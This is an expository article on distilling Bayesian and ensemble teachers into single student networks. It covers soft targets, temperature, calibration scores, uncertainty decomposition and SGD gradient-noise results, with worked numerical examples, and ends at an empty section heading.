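# Distilling the uncertainty of Bayesian teachers into student networks, and when it helps

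## Soft targets, Bayesian teachers and what a student can learn from them

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression, since a small student can run where a large teacher would be too slow or too expensive. A classifier's prediction is a vector of probabilities, one for each class. The student trains on this vector, called a soft target, whereas ordinary training uses a one-hot label, which gives probability 1 to the recorded class and 0 to all the others.

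A deterministic teacher is an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights, and it gives one prediction per input. A Bayesian teacher has a distribution over its weights, so each forward pass can draw different weights and return different probabilities, which are averaged to give the teacher's prediction. The averaged probabilities are usually better than those of a single ordinary network, but averaging ten samples takes ten passes for every input, for as long as the model is in use. A student trained on the averages needs only one pass. It may also become a better classifier than a student trained by a deterministic teacher. If it is only a faster substitute for the sampled teacher, it matters how much of the teacher's uncertainty it reproduces.

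Distillation was used from the start to train one network to imitate several. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting points, averaged their predictions and trained a single network on the averages. A network trained on labels alone classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly and the ten together classified 61.1%. The distilled network reached 60.8%, keeping most of the ensemble's gain. In the same year, Korattikara and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a Bayesian teacher and called the result Bayesian dark knowledge. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe that work as a way to avoid computationally intensive averaging at prediction time.

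### The distillation loss

A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature $T$, which divides the logits first:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the softmax temperature increases the small probabilities without changing the order of the classes. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at a temperature of 1, and 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 at a temperature of 4. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because a good teacher of handwritten digits puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. For one image of a 2, the teacher may give 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 one in a billion, and for another image the reverse. Those ratios carry information about which 2s look like 3s, but they hardly affect the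 loss at a temperature of 1. In their test, a small network made 146 errors when it trained on labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets of a larger network at a temperature of 20. The larger network made 67.

Let $y$ be the one-hot label, $p$ the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's, and let $\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ be the cross-entropy, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. With separate temperatures for teacher and student, the distillation loss for one example is

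$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T_t)},\, q^{(T_s)}\big)$$

The distillation weight $\lambda$ is the share of the loss that comes from the teacher. The student trains only on labels when $\lambda = 0$ and only on the teacher's outputs when $\lambda = 1$. Hinton and colleagues used the same high temperature $T$ for teacher and student in the teacher's term, kept the label term at a temperature of 1, and generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the labels. They also multiplied the teacher's term by $T^2$. At high temperatures, the unscaled term's gradient with respect to the student logit $z_k$ is roughly $(z_k - v_k)/(KT^2)$, where $v_k$ is the teacher's logit and both sets of logits are centred on zero. Without the $T^2$ factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and label.

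When the student's temperature is 1, the two terms merge because cross-entropy is linear in its target. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) point out in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* that the student is in effect fitting one blended target, $(1-\lambda)y + \lambda p$. For example, a teacher might give a photograph labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit (figures from an example by Fang and colleagues). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the student's target is 0.86, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01.

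Papers define the weight differently, so its values are not directly comparable. Fang and colleagues leave the label term at full strength and add $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's own entropy. The student doesn't affect that entropy, so the divergence and the cross-entropy have the same gradients. In their form, $\lambda$ can be any positive number, and $\lambda = 0.9$ corresponds to a share of 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, in the form above.

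### What makes a soft target good

Suppose 70% of the people who might label a blurred photograph would write "cat" and 30% would write "fox". The dataset contains only one person's label. The true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, are the Bayes class probabilities, which give the chance of each class given the input, under the process that generated the data.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, take these as the ideal soft target. Their reason is that the quantity a learner really wants to minimise, the expected loss on new data, already contains them:

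$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\ell(k, f(x))\Big]$$

Every class counts in proportion to its Bayes probability. A one-hot label is a single random draw from those probabilities, right on average but coarse. If the student gives 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to fox, its loss on the blurred photograph is 0.51 when the label happens to be "cat" and 0.92 when it happens to be "fox". Against the Bayes class probabilities the loss is 0.63 every time, which is also the average of the two cases. Menon and colleagues prove the general version: over random training sets, swapping one-hot labels for Bayes class probabilities leaves the expected training loss of any fixed predictor unchanged and never raises its variance. A less variable training loss is a closer guide to performance on new data. (It also bears on gradient noise, the jitter that keeps stochastic gradient descent from settling.)

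No real teacher has the Bayes class probabilities, so Menon and colleagues bound the damage an imperfect one can do. The expected squared gap between the student's distillation loss and its true expected loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p_t(x)^{\top}\ell(f(x))\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert_2\Big)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's prediction, $p^*$ the Bayes class probabilities and $N$ the number of training examples. More student data shrinks the first term and does nothing for the second, which depends only on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones. Accuracy appears nowhere in it. This is an upper bound and possibly a loose one, as its authors grant, but an experiment of theirs follows the same pattern. They trained teachers of the ResNet family, 8 to 56 layers deep, on CIFAR-100 (60,000 small images in 100 classes), and distilled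 each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate on the test set. Their probabilities, though, got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

If averaging over weights brings a teacher's probabilities closer to the Bayes class probabilities, the student should benefit even when the teacher is no more accurate. Morad and colleagues base their case for Bayesian teachers on this argument.

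Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, observe that if the teacher's softened output is meant to estimate the Bayes class probabilities, the student should simply reproduce that estimate and needs no temperature of its own. The teacher's temperature is still useful, because softening an overconfident network's output improves its estimates. It is therefore fair to ask of every experiment in this field whether a Bayesian teacher helps the student more than a well-chosen temperature would.

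### Four ways to get several predictions from one teacher

In the Bayesian account a prediction should take in every setting of the weights $\theta$ in proportion to how plausible the training data $D$ make it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, write the result, the posterior predictive, as

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

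Nobody can compute the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ exactly for a neural network, so practical methods draw $S$ weight settings from an approximation and average the outputs, normally after the softmax.

Variational inference (VI) uses optimisation to fit a distribution over the weights from a simple family, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. Every weight then has two trainable numbers, a mean and a spread. Training minimises the expected loss under the fitted distribution $q$ plus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$, which grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, a distribution fixed in advance. At prediction time, each pass draws a new value for every weight. VI needs its own training run, and Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, warns that a poor prior, a wrong likelihood or too narrow a family can leave a Bayesian network with probabilities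 no better than an ordinary network's.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It replaces the log-posterior around the trained weights $\hat\theta$ with a quadratic, which gives a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply, because a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, and wide in directions where the loss is flat. The number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights, so people approximate the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. Each draw of weights from the Gaussian gives a prediction, but a closed-form formula, the probit approximation, can replace the sampling.

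Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, and it is normally turned off once training ends. Leaving it on means that each pass uses a different random subset of units. Zhou and colleagues credit Yarin Gal with interpreting the mean of those passes as an approximate posterior predictive. Under that interpretation, the method is a form of variational inference in which each unit is either kept or dropped. It adds no parameters and can be used with any network already trained with dropout.

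Test-time augmentation runs one deterministic network, with fixed weights, on several altered copies of the same image. Morad and colleagues used ten copies with random crops and rotations and averaged the ten outputs. Like a Bayesian teacher, this produces several probability vectors and their mean, but the vectors differ for another reason. Posterior samples differ because the training data are consistent with several settings of the weights, and more data would bring them together. With augmentation, the outputs differ because the network is sensitive to crops and rotations, and it could remain so however firmly the data determined its weights. Test-time augmentation is therefore a useful comparison, because if it helps a student as much as a posterior does, the benefit probably doesn't come from the posterior.

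Distillation requires sampling from the teacher only during a single training run, instead of at every later prediction, and even training may need few samples. Morad and colleagues varied the number of samples behind each soft target. For one pair of image classifiers, going from one sample to seven raised the VI teacher's own accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and the student's by about 0.4. For another pair, the student's accuracy hardly changed. They explain that the student sees each image in many epochs, each time with a freshly drawn target. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, training on these noisy targets has about the same effect as training on their average.

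### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy only looks at the most probable class, so it cannot show whether a student's probabilities improved. Three other scores recur in this literature.

The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy computed on test data. It is the average of $-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded class. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted vector and the one-hot label, $\sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2$. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the negative log-likelihood is 0.105 and the Brier score is 0.02 if the favoured class is right. If it is wrong, they are 2.303 and 1.62. The negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it, whereas the Brier score for two classes never exceeds 2. Lower is better for both scores, and the Bayes class probabilities minimize both in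 expected value.

Expected calibration error measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Confidence here means the probability of the top class. Huang gives the usual recipe: sort the test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and weight the gaps by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

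Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Five fall in a bin with confidence 0.9, and three of those are right, so the bin's accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. The other five have confidence 0.6, and four are right, so the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. Without the bins, the model would look almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.7.

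A model whose probabilities are close to the Bayes class probabilities is well calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can be far from them. For example, a model that ignores its input and gives 1% to each of 100 equally common classes is right 1% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its negative log-likelihood is a poor 4.6. This matters for the argument about teachers because Morad and colleagues treat the two properties as nearly the same. Menon and colleagues are more careful. They suggest judging a teacher by log-loss, squared loss or calibration error on held-out data, and add that such estimates can detect bad probabilities but are imperfect.

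A student does not necessarily inherit its teacher's calibration. The distillation loss trains the student to match the teacher's whole output, so a perfect match would preserve calibration, but a small network rarely matches perfectly. Huang compares a large teacher with its small student and concludes that distillation passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

### What the average leaves out

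Unlike a deterministic teacher, a sampled teacher makes several predictions for the same input, and these can disagree. Researchers usually separate the teacher's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred image of a cat, so it remains however much training data is added. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more training data can remove it.

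A standard formula splits the total accordingly. Write $\pi$ for one sampled probability vector, $\bar\pi$ for the average over samples, and $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k$ for entropy, in nats. Then

$$H(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big] + I(y; \pi)$$

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The expected entropy, $\mathbb{E}[H(\pi)]$, measures how uncertain each sampled distribution is on average, and the mutual information, $I(y;\pi)$, measures how much the samples differ from one another. People interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty.

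Suppose two teachers classify the same input, which has two possible classes. Half of teacher A's samples are (0.9, 0.1) and half are (0.1, 0.9). Teacher B returns (0.5, 0.5) every time.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | always (0.5, 0.5) |
| Soft target (the average) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 |
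| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |

Judging by teacher B's samples, the two classes are equally likely for its input, and another thousand training examples would not change the forecast. Teacher A's samples are each fairly confident but favour opposite classes, and more data would presumably support one class over the other. Someone choosing which images to send to a human expert would want to know which case applies. A student trained on the average cannot distinguish them, because its loss depends on the samples only through their mean. Training it on one random sample at a time does not help, since by linearity the expected loss is the same.

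Averaging therefore removes the epistemic part of the signal as a separate quantity, but the averaged target can still be better than a deterministic teacher's. Menon and colleagues remark that a teacher's predictions ought mainly to reflect aleatoric uncertainty, since the ideal target is the Bayes class probabilities, which contain no ignorance about the model. Read strictly, this counts against teacher A, whose target of (0.5, 0.5) mixes in plenty of ignorance. But suppose the truth is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), with even odds. Teacher A's target is at a squared distance of 0.32 from the truth in either case. A deterministic teacher that predicts one of the two is exactly right half the time and 1.28 away the other half, which averages 0.64. Averaging halves the expected error, and by the bound of Menon and colleagues a student can use that sort of improvement, even though the target doesn't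 record the teacher's disagreement.

In real networks, the two parts are also much harder to separate than in the table. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation and ensembles. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.78 or higher for every method, and on the smaller CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. When a paper reports that a student preserved its teacher's epistemic uncertainty, it is therefore worth checking whether the student preserved more than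 the total uncertainty, which a student trained on plain averages also preserves.

### A better student or a cheaper uncertainty estimate

This work has two aims, and papers often shift between them. The first is a better student, one that is more accurate or trains more stably than it would with a deterministic teacher. The second is to estimate uncertainty with less computation. In this case the sampled teacher's estimates are already good enough, and the student only has to reproduce them in a single pass. Morad and colleagues distinguish their own work, which uses Bayesian teachers to improve the student, from earlier studies that distilled dropout ensembles to reduce the computation needed for prediction or to improve the student's uncertainty estimates.

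The right comparison depends on the aim. To show that a Bayesian teacher makes a better student, an experimenter has to beat the same student trained by a deterministic teacher whose temperature was tuned with equal care. Otherwise the gain may come from softer targets rather than the posterior. This aim doesn't require the student to represent its own ignorance, so losing the mutual information does no harm. If the aim is to estimate uncertainty with less computation, the student should be compared with the sampled teacher itself. It can succeed without any gain in accuracy, provided its probabilities stay close to the teacher's, including on inputs unlike the training data. If the application needs to separate ambiguity from ignorance, the averaged target is not enough, and the student also has to learn something about the spread of the teacher's sampled predictions.

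Experiments with known class probabilities, and those with variational and Laplace teachers for image classifiers, aim to train a better student. Temperature scaling and test-time augmentation are rival methods, since either might produce the same gain without a posterior. Researchers train single-pass students of Monte Carlo dropout mainly to estimate uncertainty with less compute. Students that output a distribution over predictions (often a Dirichlet distribution) serve the same purpose, and tests on unfamiliar data measure how well such students perform there. Work on language models tends to have this aim too, because every extra pass through a large model takes a lot of compute.

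## A synthetic test in which the true class probabilities are known

Someone who generates artificial data can calculate its Bayes class probabilities, which are unknown for real photographs. Suppose two classes are equally common and the inputs of each follow a known Gaussian distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each class at every point. To test the theory about good soft targets directly, one can train students on these probabilities, on ordinary labels, or on probabilities with a known amount of error added.

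Menon and colleagues ran such a test with two classes and ten-dimensional inputs. The classes overlap so much that even a classifier using the true probabilities is right only about 79% of the time. They fitted one linear classifier to labels and another to the true probabilities, repeated this 100 times for each training set size, and measured accuracy on 10,000 fresh points. With few training examples, the classifier fitted to the true probabilities was noticeably more accurate. The gap narrowed with many examples, because a large number of labels carries much the same information as the probabilities.

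Their variance result predicts this. Exact probabilities make the training loss less variable unless every input has only one possible label or the predictor has the same loss whichever label occurs. In the first case the probabilities are already the labels, so the benefit depends on how ambiguous the data are. Menon and colleagues also bound the student's expected loss on new data by its training loss plus a penalty that grows with the variance of the per-example losses and shrinks as examples are added.

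They then distorted the teacher's probabilities without changing its accuracy. On the same Gaussian data, they moved every probability towards or away from one half by an adjustable amount but never across it, so each distorted teacher still picked the same class as the undistorted one. Even so, the undistorted probabilities produced the most accurate student, and student accuracy fell as the squared distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones grew.

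Another of their tests used decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The data were points in a square with a checkerboard pattern of classes. Teachers four to eight questions deep each learned from 5,000 examples and then taught a student four questions deep. The teacher six questions deep had the smallest squared error and produced the best student. Shallower teachers were too simple to capture the pattern, and deeper ones varied too much from one training set to the next.

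Fang and colleagues describe this as mainly a risk-based view of distillation, meaning that it concerns the quantity a student minimises. It leaves out how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches the minimum, which is where Morad and colleagues start.

### Why exact probabilities remove the gradient noise

SGD takes one training example or a small batch, computes the gradient of its loss and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. At the best weights, these gradients average to zero over the data, but individual gradients are usually not zero, so the next example pushes the weights away again. The gradient noise $\sigma^*$ is the mean squared size of the individual gradients at the best weights.

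In the blurred photograph example, the Bayes class probabilities are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox. Suppose the student already predicts exactly these. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the cat logit is the student's probability minus the target, so it is $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$ when the label is "cat" and 0.7 when the label is "fox". The average gradient is zero, but the mean square is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, so training on the labels keeps changing the student's predictions even though they are already perfect. With a target of 0.7, the gradient is always zero.

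The same holds for any number of classes. Let $q_k$ be the student's probability for class $k$ and $t_k$ the target. The gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CE}(t, q) = -\sum_k \frac{t_k}{q_k}\,\nabla_\theta q_k$$

When the student's probabilities and the targets both equal the truth, every ratio is 1 and the sum becomes the gradient of $\sum_k q_k$. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights, so that gradient is zero for each example separately. Morad and colleagues call this interpolation, meaning that the weights that are best for new data also achieve the lowest possible loss on every training example. With one-hot labels, in contrast, the network with the lowest training loss is often overfitted.

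To turn this into convergence rates, they make assumptions that are standard in the analysis of SGD, plus one about the student:

- The expected loss is strongly quasi-convex. Roughly, the direction opposite to the gradient leads towards a unique best setting from any weights, and a constant $\mu$ measures how firmly. Two of the four theorems replace this with the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which allows several equally good settings but requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far from its minimum.
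- The loss is smooth. The gradients of single examples change at a limited rate as the weights move, with a constant $\mathcal{L}$ for the limit.
- The student is expressive enough to output the Bayes class probabilities exactly.

They also keep the true probabilities away from zero, where the cross-entropy becomes unstable. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the first assumption, and a small student may well violate the last one.

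Theorem 1 covers a student that trains on exact probabilities with a constant learning rate $\alpha$. After $t$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\mu)^t\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

Theorem 3 covers a teacher that gives the exact probabilities plus random errors that average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\mu)^t\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{2\alpha}{\mu}\,\tilde\sigma^*$$

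The convergence term, which has the exponent $t$, shrinks at the same rate in both cases. If $\alpha\mu = 0.001$, it falls to about 0.00005 of its starting value in 10,000 steps. The noise term is proportional to $\tilde\sigma^*$, the gradient noise caused by the noisy targets. It doesn't shrink with further training, so under the bound the weights can keep moving around the optimum. The bound for one-hot labels has the same form, with their own gradient noise. Theorems 2 and 4 give the corresponding bounds on the excess expected loss under the weaker condition, where the noise term is $(L\alpha/\mu)\,\tilde\sigma^*$ and $L$ is the smoothness constant of the expected loss.

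Exact probabilities also double the largest learning rate for which the guarantee holds, from $1/(2\mathcal{L})$ to $1/\mathcal{L}$ in the first pair of theorems. But the noise term contains the learning rate $\alpha$, so anyone who trains on labels can reduce the noise by lowering $\alpha$. Most practitioners already do that towards the end of training, and Morad and colleagues cut theirs tenfold halfway through their image experiments. Soft targets should therefore help less in a normal training run than a bound for a constant learning rate suggests.

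### How much error a teacher can have

For noisy targets, everything now depends on whether their gradient noise is smaller than that of labels. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the student's probability for class $k$ at the optimum, $P_k$ the true probability of the class given the input, and $\nu$ the variance of the teacher's error in each entry. If the errors in different entries are uncorrelated, Proposition 3 gives

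$$\sigma^*_{\text{labels}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \frac{\lVert g_k\rVert^2}{P_k}\Big], \qquad \sigma^*_{\text{soft}} = \nu\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \frac{\lVert g_k\rVert^2}{P_k^2}\Big]$$

Squaring $P_k$ heavily penalizes errors on improbable classes. Morad and colleagues conclude that soft targets help as long as the teacher's noise is lower than the noise inherent in the labels, and that the point at which they stop helping depends on the data, the student and the teacher.

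With two classes of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so their size cancels from the comparison. Labels contribute $1/p + 1/(1-p)$, which is $1/(p(1-p))$. Soft targets contribute $\nu\,(1/p^2 + 1/(1-p)^2)$. Soft targets have less noise when

$$\nu < \frac{p(1-p)}{1-2p(1-p)}$$

| True probability $p$ | Break-even variance with independent errors | Largest possible variance of an unbiased probability |
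|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

In this model, targets can do worse than labels only if they leave the range from 0 to 1. This holds even when the answer is nearly certain, where the limit in the middle column is much tighter. A number between 0 and 1 with average $p$ can't have a variance above $p(1-p)$, and the right-hand column shows that the break-even variance is always higher. Independent errors are also unrealistic because probabilities must add up to 1, so if the entry for cat is too high, at least one other entry has to be too low.

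Morad and colleagues deal with this in an appendix, where they draw the noisy targets from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. Its average is the true vector, and a parameter $\varepsilon$ controls how tightly the draws cluster around it. The gradient noise becomes

$$\sigma^*_{\text{Dirichlet}} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \frac{\lVert g_k\rVert^2}{P_k}\Big] = \frac{\sigma^*_{\text{labels}}}{1+\varepsilon}$$

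At $\varepsilon = 5$ the gradient noise is one sixth of that from labels, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is two thirds. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, each draw puts nearly all its probability on one class, chosen with the true probabilities, so the draws become labels and the factor goes to 1. The break-even point therefore disappears under Dirichlet noise, and soft targets have less gradient noise than labels at every value of $\varepsilon$.

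The Dirichlet shape isn't essential. A soft target is a weighted average of one-hot labels, so its gradient is the same weighted average of those labels' gradients. The squared length of an average is never more than the average of the squared lengths. So if the weights are right on average, the gradient noise of any valid soft target is at most that of labels. Within this model, a soft target can do worse than a label only if it is wrong on average. Menon and colleagues use the same reasoning for their variance result, but apply it to losses instead of gradients.

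The average of $m$ independent labels for the same input has $1/m$ of the variance of one label, so a Dirichlet target with $\varepsilon = 5$ is as precise as the average of six people's labels. A target with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is equivalent to averaging 1.5 labels.

### The experiment with five Gaussian classes

Morad and colleagues generated 50,000 points in 30 dimensions, with five equally common classes, and used half for training and half for testing. They set each coordinate of a class centre to −1, 0 or 1 at random and scattered the points around the centres with variance 2.5 in every direction. Two centres are typically about four standard deviations apart, so most points clearly belong to one class and a minority are ambiguous. The true probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

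$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$ and $\sigma^2 = 2.5$. The student was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which they trained for 45,000 steps of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.0005. They trained 22 students in the main comparison. One had the labels, one the true probabilities, and two had Dirichlet-perturbed probabilities with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The remaining 18 had blends of labels and perturbed probabilities with different distillation weights.

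The test loss of all the students fell equally fast at first, as expected if the convergence term doesn't depend on the targets. The student trained on the true probabilities then settled smoothly at the lowest achievable loss. The others levelled off at higher losses and kept fluctuating, more so with noisier targets. Students trained on less noisy probabilities were also more accurate, and their accuracy fluctuated less.

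To examine the noise more closely, they varied $\varepsilon$ and repeated each run 15 times. They measured the average loss and accuracy in the last part of training, and how much each fluctuated around its moving average. All four measures followed fitted curves based on $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The theorems cover the loss and the weights but not accuracy, so the accuracy result goes beyond them. The pattern is also notable because it appeared in a network with hidden layers, whose loss is not convex.

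In other respects, the test suited the theory. As the formula assumes, the errors were independent from point to point and averaged zero. The student could also represent the true probabilities. In the formula for $P(k \mid x)$, the term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for all classes and cancels, leaving a softmax of linear functions of the input. A network with no hidden layer can output that exactly, and so can one with two layers of 128 units.

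The blends show how much weight the labels should have when the teacher is noisy. Morad and colleagues measured each student's average distance from the best possible loss after step 20,000, and found that the best distillation weight depended on the noise level. Counting labels suggests where it should lie. If a noisy target is worth $1+\varepsilon$ labels and the real label is worth one, the most precise blend weights them in proportion, with

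$$\lambda = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

This comes to 0.86 at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The blend is then as informative as $2+\varepsilon$ labels, so the gradient noise falls to one seventh of its value with labels alone at $\varepsilon = 5$, and to two fifths at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Even a very noisy teacher should get some weight, as long as its errors average to zero and are independent of the labels.

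### Teachers whose errors do not average out

A trained network differs from the teacher in the experiment. If its weights are fixed, it makes the same error on the same image in every epoch. A wrong label also stays wrong throughout training, but labelling mistakes are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel across similar images. A network that is overconfident about one blurred image of a cat is probably overconfident about all similar images, so its errors do not cancel and they shift the point to which the student converges. This is statistical bias, which the theorems of Morad and colleagues exclude by assuming that errors have zero mean and are independent of the input.

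Suppose the teacher always gives 0.9 for cat when the true probability is 0.7. A student trained only on the teacher's output will converge to 0.9. Its gradient is then exactly zero for every example, as it would be with a perfect teacher, and its learning curve can be perfectly smooth. But its expected negative log-likelihood is 0.765, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities. A student trained on labels would fluctuate around 0.7. A steadier learning curve is therefore no evidence that the teacher's probabilities are closer to the truth, because any fixed teacher that the student can match exactly removes the gradient noise.

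Sampling the weights of a Bayesian teacher does not remove this bias. Fresh samples in each epoch make the target vary around the teacher's average prediction, and drawing more samples only brings the target closer to that average. The posterior is useful to the extent that this average is closer to the true class probabilities than a deterministic teacher's prediction is.

An earlier analysis of SGD has the bias in it explicitly. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, studied self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. For linear models they show that the student's gradient on example $i$ is

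$$\nabla f_i(x) - \lambda\,\nabla f_i(\theta)$$

where $f_i$ is the ordinary loss against the label, $x$ the student's weights and $\theta$ the teacher's. (For deeper networks this is an approximation.) Both gradients come from the same example and contain the same accident of labelling, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the noise. If the teacher is already at the optimum and $\lambda = 1$, the cancellation there is complete. A worse teacher leaves some noise behind, hence the "partial" in the title.

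The subtraction also pulls the student off course, because the teacher's gradients do not average to zero unless the teacher is at the optimum. For a learning rate $\gamma$, the combined effect on the final error is proportional to

$$N(\lambda) = \lambda^2\,\lVert \nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f_i(x^*) - \lambda \nabla f_i(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the bias and the second is the remaining noise. Only the noise is multiplied by the learning rate $\gamma$, so as $\gamma$ gets smaller, the bias grows relative to the noise and the best distillation weight moves towards zero. In the zero-mean model the best weight depends only on the noise levels, so the two theories predict different best weights for a long run with a small learning rate.

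Safaryan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on features that a larger network had extracted from CIFAR-10. With a teacher trained by ordinary SGD, an intermediate distillation weight gave a lower training loss than labels alone. With a teacher much nearer the optimum, a higher weight was always better. They also removed the bias by adding the missing average gradient, $\lambda \nabla f(\theta)$, back to each step. The corrected and uncorrected students had similar gradient variance, both lower than with plain SGD, but the corrected one reached a lower training loss. This comparison isolates the effect of the bias on training loss fairly well, but it doesn't measure the effect on new data.

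*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) bounds the student's error on new data. It treats the best student as the quantity to estimate and the true (Bayes) class probabilities as an unknown needed along the way, which the teacher estimates. Like the bounds of Menon and colleagues, its bounds include the teacher's distance from the true probabilities.

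Dao and colleagues distinguish two ways for a teacher to be biased. An underfitted teacher is too simple for the data. An overfitted teacher has memorised the labels of its training images, so its outputs on those images are close to one-hot and the student gains little from them. The theory of Menon and colleagues avoids overfitting by assuming that teacher and student learn from separate samples, but in practice they often share a training set. To reduce the effect of overfitting, Dao and colleagues propose cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and gets the soft targets for each part from a teacher trained on the others. To counter underfitting, they add a correction to the loss that uses the observed labels to offset the teacher's error. They report that these changes consistently improve results on tabular and image data. Neither remedy needs a posterior, so when a Bayesian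 teacher beats an ordinary one trained on the same images, this may be partly because its soft targets are less overfitted, a benefit that cross-fitting could also provide.

The target closest to the true probabilities isn't always the best one for the student. When Menon and colleagues varied the temperature of an image classifier used as a teacher, its squared error was lowest at 2, but the student was most accurate at 3. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) gives an example in the opposite direction. A linear model learns from Gaussian data with some wrong labels and then teaches a copy of itself, and the best soft labels for the copy are consistently more extreme than the original model's probabilities. Calibrating a teacher better therefore won't necessarily improve its student. This is consistent with the bound of Menon and colleagues, which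 is only an upper limit on the student's error.

### Students that cannot represent the truth

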